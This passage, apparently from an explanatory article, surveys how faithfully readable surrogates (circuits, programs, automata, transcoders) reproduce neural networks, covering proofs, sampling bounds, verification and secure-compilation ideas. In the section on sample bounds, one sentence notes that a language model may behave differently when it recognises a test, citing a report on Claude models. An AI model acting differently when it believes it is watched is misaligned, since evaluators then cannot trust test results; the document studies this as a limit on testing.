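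They also tried to build proofs from an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, and got a bound of 0 every time, even though that explanation makes correct observations about the neurons. So a bad bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, while a good one is strong evidence for it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of explanations obtained by any method.

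Proofs about larger models are difficult mainly because worst-case errors multiply. Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately and had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) presents a method that could write proofs automatically, but the method has the same difficulty. A crosscoder describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The error bound grows from layer to layer, as it does for approximate bisimulation. The experiments used language models trained on children's stories, the main one with 33 million parameters. The method gave useful bounds within an MLP layer but not for a full model.

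As of 2026, published certificates for surrogates seem to cover either every input of a very small network or small regions around chosen inputs of a larger one.

### Exact surrogates that are too large to read

Another approach is to construct a surrogate that equals the network on every input. In a doctoral thesis, Schlüter (2025) converts piecewise linear networks, which include ReLU networks, into decision trees. Each branch tests a linear inequality, and each leaf contains a linear formula. The tree for f first tests whether x is below 0 and returns 0 if it is. Otherwise it tests whether x is above 10, returning 10 if it is and x if it isn't. Schlüter's method also prunes paths that no input can follow, such as one that requires x to be both below 0 and above 10.

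By the three-line argument for direct comparison, this map from networks to trees is fully abstract if "equivalent" means "gives the same output on every input". But it doesn't guarantee a short explanation. The digit network of Hadad and colleagues has 24 hidden neurons, so its tree could need up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) leaves before pruning. Each leaf would contain formulas in 784 pixel values. Software can search such a tree for unfair or unstable decisions, and people can look at two-dimensional slices of it, but nobody could read the whole tree.

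Milner's fully abstract model of PCF has a similar weakness. It is built from the language's own terms and treats two terms as equal when no context distinguishes them. It therefore matches the language exactly, but we learn little about equivalence from it beyond what we needed to know to build it.

Ralph Loader later proved, in work published in 2001, that this difficulty is partly unavoidable. He studied finitary PCF, a version of the language whose only data are truth values and which has no recursion, just a constant that never finishes computing. No algorithm can decide whether two terms of finitary PCF are equivalent in every context, even though each type has only finitely many functions to consider. This is because terms can take functions as arguments, and no algorithm can decide in general which functions a program can define. For example, no program can define parallel-or. A fully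 abstract model of finitary PCF therefore can't come with a general procedure for calculating and comparing the meanings of terms.

Loader's theorem doesn't apply to a feed-forward network behind an interface, because the network's inputs are numbers, not functions. If linear inequalities describe the permitted inputs, an exact verifier for ReLU networks will eventually reach an answer.

### How hard the general problems are

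A verifier that is guaranteed to finish can still take a very long time. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can verify every such network in polynomial time. Some networks are still easy to verify, especially if few of their neurons can switch between active and inactive within the region.

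Finding a good circuit is also hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the task are intractable for fully connected networks, including some that ask for the smallest circuit, and that allowing approximate answers often doesn't help. Quasi-minimal circuits are an exception. A binary search finds one in a network of a million components with about 20 faithfulness tests, while a single pass of the greedy search needs a million tests. But each test may require solving a hard verification problem.

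Marzouk and de la Higuera proved in 2020 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent ReLU language model and a weighted automaton assign the same value to every string. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which lets a network store unlimited information in a single activation. On a real computer, a network with 100 activations of 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰ states. It is therefore a finite automaton, but one far too large to compare state by state.

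A contract that limits the length of the input makes the problem easier. If strings have at most 20 symbols, the recurrent network's 20 steps can be written out as a feed-forward network, which a verifier can compare with the automaton. The verifier then has to handle 20 copies of every neuron, and the certificate doesn't cover longer strings.

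## Testing agreement where proof is out of reach

Nobody can yet prove that a readable surrogate agrees with a whole large language model over a useful range of prompts, so people test both on a sample of inputs and estimate how often the two would disagree on other inputs. The estimate is less reliable the more later inputs differ from the sample.

### What a sample without disagreements shows

Suppose a network and its surrogate disagree on a proportion p of the inputs in some distribution. If a tester draws n inputs independently from that distribution, the probability of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). When p = 3/n, this bound is e⁻³, or just under 0.05. A tester who sees no disagreement in n inputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n.

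With n = 3,000, the bound is 0.001, or one disagreement in 1,000 inputs. A context that makes 1,000 independent calls could still have a 63% chance of producing at least one disagreement. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many inputs.

The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose the clipping network f and its surrogate s(x) = x receive readings from a sensor, and one reading in 10,000 is above 10 while the rest are between 0 and 10. A sample of 3,000 readings has a 74% chance of containing none above 10. In that case, the tester will correctly conclude that the disagreement rate is below 0.001, since the true rate is 0.0001. If a fault later pushes every reading above 10, f and s will disagree every time.

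When a context supplies only one group of inputs, the bound is 0.001 divided by that group's share of the test distribution.

| Group's share of the test distribution | Expected number in 3,000 samples | Bound if the context supplies only this group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 300 | 1% |
| 1% | 30 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 100% |

Drawing 3,000 inputs from the rare group alone brings its bound back to 0.1%, but a tester can do this only for groups they have thought of.

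The bound also assumes that the researcher fixed the surrogate before drawing the sample. If a researcher tries 1,000 circuits on the same inputs and reports one that never disagreed with the network, that circuit may have passed by luck. Allowing for all 1,000 raises the bound from 3/n to about 10/n.

A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case agreement on test prompts may not carry over to ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested.

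### Searching for the worst prompts

A circuit usually gives slightly different probabilities from the full model on every prompt, so counting exact disagreements is uninformative. A tester can instead measure the error on each prompt and bound a high percentile of it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, calculate how many samples this takes. With 59 independent samples, the largest observed error is at least the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence. This is the 3/n bound in another form, since 3/59 is about 5%. For the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence, one of their calculations requires 31,236 samples.

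They then looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. One predicts the recipient's name in a sentence about two people, one predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, and one completes a range of years with a later year. For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the activations outside the circuit. They measured error by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

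| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Next parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The recipient circuit's worst prompts often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active on these prompts. The prompts used only eight objects, so other objects might give worse results.

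For the parameter circuit, seven of the ten worst cases shared the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the real prompt. These failures therefore depend partly on the choice of replacement activations, which is known to affect circuit scores.

The year circuit did well. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. These cases arise because a prompt with a late year such as 94 leaves few valid answers, while a corrupted prompt with the year 01 allows almost any.

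Some rare inputs are easy to find because the model gets them wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits separately on prompts that the model answers correctly and prompts that it doesn't. On the recipient task in GPT-2 small, with average activations replacing everything outside the circuit, four circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuits mostly gave the right answer where the model gave the wrong one, and choosing at random would have matched the model about half the time.

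An overall score hides this because the model's errors are rare. On one test set, GPT-2 small got 225 of 26,000 prompts wrong. A circuit that matches 99.5% of the model's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones would still agree with it on about 98.8% of all prompts. An engineer who used the circuit to find out when the model fails would miss most of the failures.

Part of the problem is that models tend to make errors on close calls, where a small change can alter the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. For a circuit from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, this matching lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. But on the recipient task, agreement remained lower for errors than for correct answers in every configuration they reported.

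They also added 63 combinations of an attention head and a prompt position to the published recipient circuit. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

Searching for failures is easier when the surrogate is a program. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers whose restricted architecture lets researchers extract the learned computation as Python code. A formal verifier searches the code for inputs that violate the task's specification, and running the program confirms each one. In one case, the program correctly counts seven occurrences of a symbol but can't return that count, because seven isn't among its possible outputs.

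### Simplified models on unfamiliar brackets and code

Another kind of test uses inputs that differ systematically from those used to build the surrogate. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with two-layer transformers trained to predict which type of bracket closes next. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

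Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer in three ways. An attention head scores each position by comparing a query vector with that position's key vector, and the scores determine how much it attends to each position. The first method kept only the few directions in which these vectors vary most. The second grouped similar vectors and replaced each with the centre of its group. The third left the vectors unchanged but made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. The first two methods were fitted on 1,000 training strings, while the third used no data.

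They compared each simplified model with the original on several test sets:

- strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, but different bracket types;
- short and long strings with new patterns;
- strings nested more deeply than any in training.

With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

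The third method stayed close to the original on every test set except the deeper strings. The original was right about 75% of the time on those, and the simplified model did slightly better, so its accuracy overstated the network's. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the first two methods kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that matter for unfamiliar strings. Fitting them on more varied strings might help, but a feature can matter to the network and still account for little of the variation in its vectors.

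They repeated the first method on four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. The simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for repeating a name from earlier in the function and for closing brackets, and smaller for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. But there was no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. In code written by people, other clues often indicate which bracket comes next, so an imprecise head may do less harm.

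A fidelity score can also stay the same while the surrogate's usefulness changes. In 2026, Eshbaugh added prediction errors to the comparison of networks and linear surrogates on Californian house prices. Fidelity was almost the same for middle incomes and for the top tenth, but the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network for middle incomes (a typical error of 0.718 against 0.519) and better for the top tenth (0.841 against 0.927). An engineer could not have detected this reversal from the fidelity scores alone.

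### Programs that matched on longer inputs

Some surrogates have done well on inputs unlike the network's training data. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracted short RASP programs from small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble a transformer's, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging what they contain.

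The method first translates the whole network into a program. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations. The program can be enormous, so the method then removes lines that barely affect the output and replaces learned matrices with simple rules such as "select the previous position". Huang and colleagues accept a program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gives the same answers as the network at every position that counts.

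The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying, at least one network still worked on the longer inputs, and the researchers could extract programs from these networks. On 17 formal languages, 14 networks handled the longer inputs, and the researchers extracted programs from nine of them. They extracted no programs from networks that failed on the longer inputs.

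One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. A one-layer network translated into a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network into one of 16,201,616 lines, but both programs shrank to three lines. The short program calculates how often each character occurs and uses that frequency as the character's score.

This shows that a short program can match a network on inputs three times as long as any the network was trained on. Huang and colleagues also fitted the programs on lengths up to 150, so the result doesn't show that a program would match the network on inputs longer than those used to fit the program.

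A further experiment came closer to testing this. It used six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs up to length 50 but failed on longer ones, and fitted simplified versions on the short inputs only. The fitting worked for three of the six, but those simplified versions did not match the networks on longer inputs, so they couldn't explain how the networks fail, which is what an engineer would want to know.

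The programs also come closer to satisfying preservation than circuits do. For the most-frequent-character task, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks had seven different pruned graphs, but all ten networks gave the same program. For deciding whether a string contains more zeros or ones, ten networks had six graphs and one program. This is possible because a program doesn't record which layer or head carries out each step. The programs agreed less for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, where seven networks gave four programs.

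### Rerunning the extraction

The 3/n bound applies to one fixed surrogate. Full abstraction is a claim about the method that produces surrogates, so a tester also has to check how the method behaves when its data or settings change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for circuits from GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

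Circuit discovery usually gives each edge a score for its effect on the output, averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's exact effect varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half the average. With the faster approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. When edges have similar scores, a slightly different set of prompts can therefore change which ones are kept.

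They measured this by bootstrapping, or drawing a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, with repetition allowed. Over 100 draws for each model and task, the average overlap between the resulting circuits' edges was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. One likely reason bootstrapping caused more variation is that each sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, so each circuit depends on fewer distinct examples.

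The circuits also disagreed with the model's answer on 44% of prompts on average in the bootstrap runs, compared with 15% in the paraphrasing runs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the paraphrasing runs left out subject–verb agreement, which was a hard task for the method. In one Llama model, the circuits disagreed with the model on about three-quarters of that task's prompts. Some of the instability therefore comes from circuits that would fail any test of faithfulness.

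But circuits that are about equally faithful can differ. In the same Llama model, two choices of settings for the later-year task gave circuits with 28 and 10 edges. They disagreed with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts, respectively, and shared only three edges.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overlap from at least 100 bootstrap runs, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The overlap measures only whether the method gives repeatable results, so a method that always returned the same wrong circuit would score perfectly.

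### When two histories are the same state

When the surrogate is an automaton, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, provides a more thorough test. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is acceptable after both or after neither. The smallest automaton for a language has one state for each class of equivalent histories. Each continuation acts as a context, and the history fills its hole.

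Balanced brackets show why the continuations must be long enough. After "((" and after "(((", the next symbol can be either an opening or a closing bracket, so looking one symbol ahead can't separate the two histories. The continuation "))" does separate them, because it balances only the first. A run of closing brackets can separate any two different numbers of open brackets in the same way, so an automaton for the whole language would need infinitely many states.

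Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turn this idea into a test. Their extreme example of what next-symbol tests can miss is a game based on Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

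Their test compares a trained network with an automaton that describes the true rules. It has two parts:

- **Compression.** Take two histories that lead to the same state of the automaton, and check whether the network accepts the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** Take two histories that lead to different states, and check whether the network separates them with the right continuations.

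If the automaton is a proposed surrogate, a compression error is a missed difference, because the surrogate merges two histories the network treats differently. A distinction error can be a false alarm, where the surrogate separates two histories the network treats alike.

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. The automaton was the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions that followed shortest routes, shortest routes with some random variation, or random walks.

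| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Pairs that pass compression | Separating continuations found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest with variation | about 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% |

Even the best network often accepted different continuations after two routes to the same intersection with the same destination, although every network seems to have learned the map when judged only by its next turn. The exact percentages depend on a threshold, since the test counts a continuation as accepted only if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Two nearly equal probabilities, one just above 1% and one just below, would count as a difference.

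The detour experiment doesn't rely on this comparison. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid directions 99% of the time. This fell to 66% when 1% of turns were detours and to 6% when 10% were. The network trained on random walks still succeeded 51% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were detours.

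The street map is therefore a poor surrogate for the first network in a context that sometimes overrides the network's choices, even though the two agree almost perfectly when no choices are overridden. It is a much better surrogate for the third network. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on championship games did badly on both parts of the test and played poorly after forced moves, while one trained on artificial games did well on both parts and still played almost perfectly after forced moves.

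### How much of a language model a replacement reproduces

Researchers have also built surrogates that replace large parts of a language model and can run on any prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Their replacement model keeps the original's attention layers and replaces its MLP outputs with these reconstructions.

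For an 18-layer model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To avoid tokens that are trivial to predict, the researchers kept only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text might be higher. The two models disagree partly because reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a second version of the surrogate, made separately for each prompt. It uses the attention patterns from the original's run and adds a correction wherever a reconstruction is wrong, so its output matches the original's exactly. The corrections would produce this match however bad the features were, so it isn't evidence of faithfulness. The informative test is to change a feature and see whether the original responds as the surrogate does. They report that the responses were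 generally consistent, with some deviations.

More than a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, still gives the figure of about 50%. Some figures for particular prompts are much higher. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. That test used 50 prompts for each stage of the memory process under study. Even a perfect score on 50 prompts would bound the disagreement rate at about 6%, and only for prompts of that kind.

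Which replacement agrees best with the original can also depend on the measure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) builds replacements for MLP layers from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a small trained correction. In a Gemma model with four billion parameters, these replacements reproduced the original's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP layers' outputs considerably worse. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. For an engineer who uses only those predictions, the neuron-based replacements are the better choice, provided the prompts resemble those in the test.

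Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points. Of about 32,000 features, only 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those closely matched a single neuron in the language model. Most of the other features changed from run to run, so an explanation that relies on them may describe one training run of the transcoder instead of the language model.

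### After the weights change

Companies often fine-tune or compress a network after someone has explained it, but there seem to be few direct tests of whether an old surrogate still fits the new version. Méloux and colleagues found that circuit discovery was about equally unstable in a base Llama model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. That result is about the discovery method and doesn't show whether a circuit from the base model would work in the fine-tuned one.

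Huang and colleagues saved checkpoints while training a network to copy strings without repeated symbols. After 1,400 training steps, the network copied 99.9% of strings of up to 50 symbols correctly, but no extracted program matched it well enough. The finished network copied all of them correctly and did yield a program. Accuracy on short strings therefore barely distinguished the version that had a short program as a surrogate from the one that did not. The difference was clearer on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, where the checkpoint copied 81% correctly and the finished network copied 99%.

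Compression may cause similar problems. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier research on image classifiers in which removing small weights mostly harmed performance on a subset of examples that people also found hard. If the same happens in a compressed language model, a surrogate could keep its average score but fail on those inputs.

The test is easy to repeat when the network changes. If the surrogate stays fixed and nobody used the 3,000 test inputs to train or compress the new network, an engineer can run the new network on the same inputs and get a new 3/n bound. The engineer should also test separate samples of long, rare and difficult inputs, because a change to the network can affect its behavior on those without affecting agreement on typical inputs.

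## Claiming only that a chosen property carries over

An engineer may need only one guarantee from a surrogate, for example that a controller's output never exceeds a safe limit. A surrogate can support this guarantee even if it differs from the network on most inputs. Researchers in secure compilation, who study how to translate programs so that they stay safe when surrounded by hostile code, have faced a similar choice between full equivalence and a single guarantee.

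### Contexts as attackers

In *Protection in Programming-Language Translations*, Abadi (1998) proposed treating a context as an attacker and using full abstraction to judge whether a translation is secure. One example is Java, which a compiler translates into a lower-level language called bytecode. A Java class can have a private field, which code outside the class can't read. A class nested inside it can read the field, but bytecode has no nested classes. The compiler therefore separates the two classes and adds a method that returns the field's value, which other bytecode in the same package can call. Two objects that hold different secrets may then be equivalent in every Java context but not in every bytecode context, so the translation doesn't preserve equivalence and the secret leaks.

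Abadi pointed out that full abstraction doesn't guarantee security, since a program that broadcasts a secret is insecure even before translation. In one case where full abstraction seemed hard to achieve, Abadi thought the most realistic option might be to specify which properties a translation preserves, but did not yet know how to write such specifications precisely.

### Robust property preservation

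Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, developed this option. They describe a run by its trace, which is the sequence of inputs, outputs and other events that the outside world can see. A trace property π is a set of allowed traces. A program P robustly satisfies π if every trace of C[P] is in π, for every context C. A compiler robustly preserves π if, for every source program P,

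if C[P] satisfies π for every source context C, then D[⟦P⟧] satisfies π for every target context D.

Patrignani and Garg (2018), in *Robustly-Safe Compilation, or Efficient Secure Compilation*, give the example of a function that must request a PIN before charging a bank card more than 10 euros. An attacker at a lower level may be able to jump past the check straight to the payment. The compiler preserves the property only if something in the compiled system prevents such jumps.

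Abate and colleagues distinguish several classes of property. The examples in the last column apply them to networks.

| Class | What it restricts | Example for a loan network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety property | One run, where a finite part is enough to show a violation | The loan limit never exceeds 50,000 |
| Trace property | One run, possibly infinite | Every application eventually gets an answer |
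| Hyperproperty | Several runs of one program | Changing only the postcode never changes the decision |
| Relational property | Runs of different programs | The new version never lends more than the old one |

A compiler preserves all trace properties exactly when every trace that a target context can produce with ⟦P⟧ is one that some source context can produce with P. Suppose the compiler preserves them, and let π be the set of traces that source contexts can produce with P. Then P robustly satisfies π, so ⟦P⟧ must too. Conversely, if source contexts can reproduce every target trace, those traces lie in every property that P robustly satisfies.

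For trace properties, the source context can differ for each trace. Hyperproperties need a single source context C for each P and D, so that C[P] has exactly the same traces as D[⟦P⟧]. The strongest criterion, which covers relations between any number of programs, needs one source context that works for every program. *Misquoted No More* (2026) proves that a compiler for F\*, a language for writing verified programs, including programs that perform input and output, meets this criterion. The criterion also implies full abstraction.

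### Arguments for each criterion

Full abstraction alone doesn't guarantee that even safety properties are preserved. *Fully Abstract and Robust Compilation And how to reconcile the two, abstractly* (Abate, Busi and Tsampas, 2020) gives an example in which source programs take a truth value and return a number. The compiler represents the truth values as 0 and 1, and makes every compiled program return 42 on any other number. This compiler is fully abstract, because all compiled programs behave alike on the extra inputs, so no context can use those inputs to tell two programs apart. But a source program that always returns 0 compiles to one that returns 42 on the extra inputs, which violates the safety property of never outputting 42.

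Conversely, a compiler can preserve every trace property and hyperproperty without being fully abstract. Abate and colleagues consider a compiler that leaves programs unchanged but allows target contexts to read their code. This doesn't help an attacker violate a property of a single program, because a source context could have contained a copy of that program's code. But a target context can distinguish two equivalent programs that differ only in code that never runs.

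One reason to preserve only chosen properties is that full abstraction can require inefficient protections that have nothing to do with security. Patrignani and Garg note that equivalent programs may have to compile to machine code of the same size, because a context could otherwise tell them apart. They find that preserving only safety properties is easier to prove and often allows more efficient code. Abate and colleagues add that hiding every difference between equivalent programs is hopeless if an attacker can measure something like running time, whereas safety properties can still hold.

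Full abstraction doesn't require anyone to list the important properties in advance, as long as the chosen equivalence captures them. Abate, Busi and Tsampas observe that fully abstract compilers often protect secrets and data in practice, though the definition doesn't guarantee this. They also prove that every fully abstract compiler carries over some translated version of each property, but the translated version may be so weak that every program satisfies it. Despite the published shortcomings of full abstraction, *Formalization of security* (2026) describes it as desirable for compilers.

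### Which side the network is on

People reason about a surrogate and run the network, just as they reason about a compiler's source program and run its target. So when a property carries over, the surrogate corresponds to the source and the network to the target, even though the extraction method maps networks to surrogates. The direction of full abstraction also changes. Abadi mainly wanted equivalent sources to have equivalent translations. The counterpart here is that networks with equivalent surrogates are equivalent, which is reflection for the extraction method.

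The weaker claim is that if the surrogate satisfies a given property in every context of a given class, the network does too. If the surrogate violates the property in one of those contexts, the network may or may not violate it.

The example with 42 also works for networks. Suppose every network in a class returns 42 as an error code when a sensor reading is outside the range from 0 to 10, and each surrogate accepts only readings in that range and gives the same outputs as its network on them. The map from networks to surrogates is fully abstract, because two networks agree on all readings exactly when their surrogates agree on all the readings they accept. But the property "the output never exceeds 10" may hold for a surrogate in every context and fail for its network when a reading is out of range.

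A claim about one property can also hold in contexts where equivalence fails. A program that reads the weights can distinguish the clipping network f from its rescaled version f′, but it can't make either network return more than 10. A program that measures response times can't do so either.

If the surrogate's outputs only approximately match the network's, the property has to change when it carries over. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, show how to calculate the change from a relation between source traces and target traces. For example, suppose the surrogate's output is within 0.5 of the network's on every permitted input. If the surrogate's output never exceeds 10, the network's never exceeds 10.5. To guarantee a limit of 10 for the network, an engineer has to prove a limit of 9.5 for the surrogate. Xiang and Shao made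 the same adjustment when they enlarged the unsafe region by their error bound before checking a compressed network.

### An upper bound for the clipping network

A surrogate that always errs in the same direction doesn't need an error bound. For inputs x ≥ 0, the network f returns the smaller of x and 10, and the surrogate s returns x. So f(x) ≤ s(x), and any upper bound on s is also an upper bound on f.

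This extends to larger systems if the context is increasing, meaning that higher replies from the network never lead to a lower later input or a lower final result. Suppose the context makes a fixed number of calls and keeps all inputs at 0 or above. We can compare a run that uses f with a run that uses s:

1. Both runs submit the same first input.
2. Suppose that at some call the run with f submits x, the run with s submits y, and x ≤ y. Then f(x) ≤ s(x) ≤ s(y), because x isn't negative and s is an increasing function.
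3. If this is true of every call so far, the next input in the run with f is again at most the next input in the run with s, because the context is increasing.

The final result with f is therefore at most the final result with s. The proof doesn't assume that f is increasing, which is convenient because that property is usually much easier to check for a surrogate than for a network.

The feedback loop that starts at 0 and replaces x with f(x) + 1 is a context of this kind. After 20 steps, the loop with s reaches 20, so the loop with f can't be above 20, and it is in fact at 11. The bound is correct even though the two runs separate at step 12 and only the loop with s grows forever. The same reasoning applies to an alarm that sounds whenever x is above 25. If it stays silent for 20 steps with s, it also stays silent with f. But if the threshold is 15, the alarm sounds with s, and the engineer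 can't tell from this whether it would sound with f.

The guarantee fails in a context that reverses the order. Suppose the surrounding software calculates 10 − f(x), and the result must be at most −1 when x = 12. The surrogate gives −2, which meets the requirement, but the network gives 0, which does not. Since f(x) ≤ s(x) implies 10 − f(x) ≥ 10 − s(x), the surrogate provides only a lower bound on the result. An upper bound requires a surrogate that never exceeds f, such as the constant 0. The guarantee also fails for negative inputs, where s is below f.

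A surrogate can give a good bound and still be a poor description. The constant u(x) = 10 is at least f(x) for every input. In the feedback loop it gives a limit of 11, which is where the network settles and much better than the limit from s. But a reader can learn almost nothing else about f from u.

A surrogate that bounds the network from above also doesn't guarantee that hyperproperties or relational properties carry over. For example, the hyperproperty "the output doesn't depend on the input" holds for u but not for f. A relational property compares two networks, such as f and g(x) = ReLU(x). For inputs of 0 or more, s is an upper bound for both, so it can be the surrogate for each. The property "the second network never returns more than the first" then holds for the surrogates, because they are identical, but it fails for f and g at x = 12, where f returns 10 and g returns 12.

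### Smaller networks that bound the original

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) constructs one-sided surrogates automatically. Given a network N with a single output, the method builds a smaller network N̄ with N(x) ≤ N̄(x). If a verifier proves that N̄ never exceeds c on the permitted inputs, N can't exceed c on them either. Adding a few neurons can often put properties that involve several outputs into this form.

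They first split each hidden neuron into up to four copies, without changing the network's output. After the split, each neuron's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value can move the final output in only one direction. Two neurons in the same layer can then merge if they share that sign and direction. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two old weights if raising the neuron raises the output, and the smaller one otherwise.

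In one of their examples, merging two neurons replaces

8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) with 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output rises from 40 to 48. The new output is never lower than the old one as long as x₁ and x₂ aren't negative, which is guaranteed if they come from earlier ReLU neurons. (The paper states the bound for every network input, but it can fail in the first hidden layer if inputs are negative. For example, merging ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−2x) gives 2·ReLU(−x), which lowers the output at x = −1 from 3 to 2. Shifting the inputs so that none is negative avoids this.)

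Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, but the resulting bound may be too loose. If the verifier finds an input where N̄ exceeds c, the method runs the original network on that input. If N exceeds c too, the property is false. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the method splits a merged neuron and tries again. Each split keeps N̄ above N and never raises N̄. If each verification ends, the whole process must end too, because after enough splits no neurons remain merged.

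Elboher and colleagues tested the method with the Marabou verifier on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, limiting each run to 20 hours.

| | Two properties of the advice (90 queries) | Robustness to small input changes (900 queries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Solved without merging | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Median time without merging | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
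| Average final size with merging | 385 nodes | 104.4 nodes |
| Original size | 310 nodes | 310 nodes |

The median times cover only queries that both versions solved. For robustness, merging made most queries much faster but left 88 more unsolved. For the other two properties, the final networks were larger than the originals on average, because the initial splitting can quadruple the number of neurons, but they were still faster to verify. A person can't read a network of 100 or more nodes as an explanation, so these surrogates are useful mainly for verification.

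*DeepAbstract* (2020) clusters neurons that behave similarly on some inputs, merges them, and shows how to transfer verification results back to the original network. Later work includes *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which combines abstraction with verifiers that output a proof of their answer.

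### Checking the inputs at run time

If a guarantee holds only for some inputs, we need a way to detect the others. For the upper bound on f, one line of code can check that x isn't negative. For a network that takes camera images, engineers often start from an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate safely, such as driving in daylight on dry roads. But *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the boundaries of these conditions don't always match boundaries in the network's input data. A car can be on a dry road in daylight while dirt on the lens produces images unlike any in the training data.

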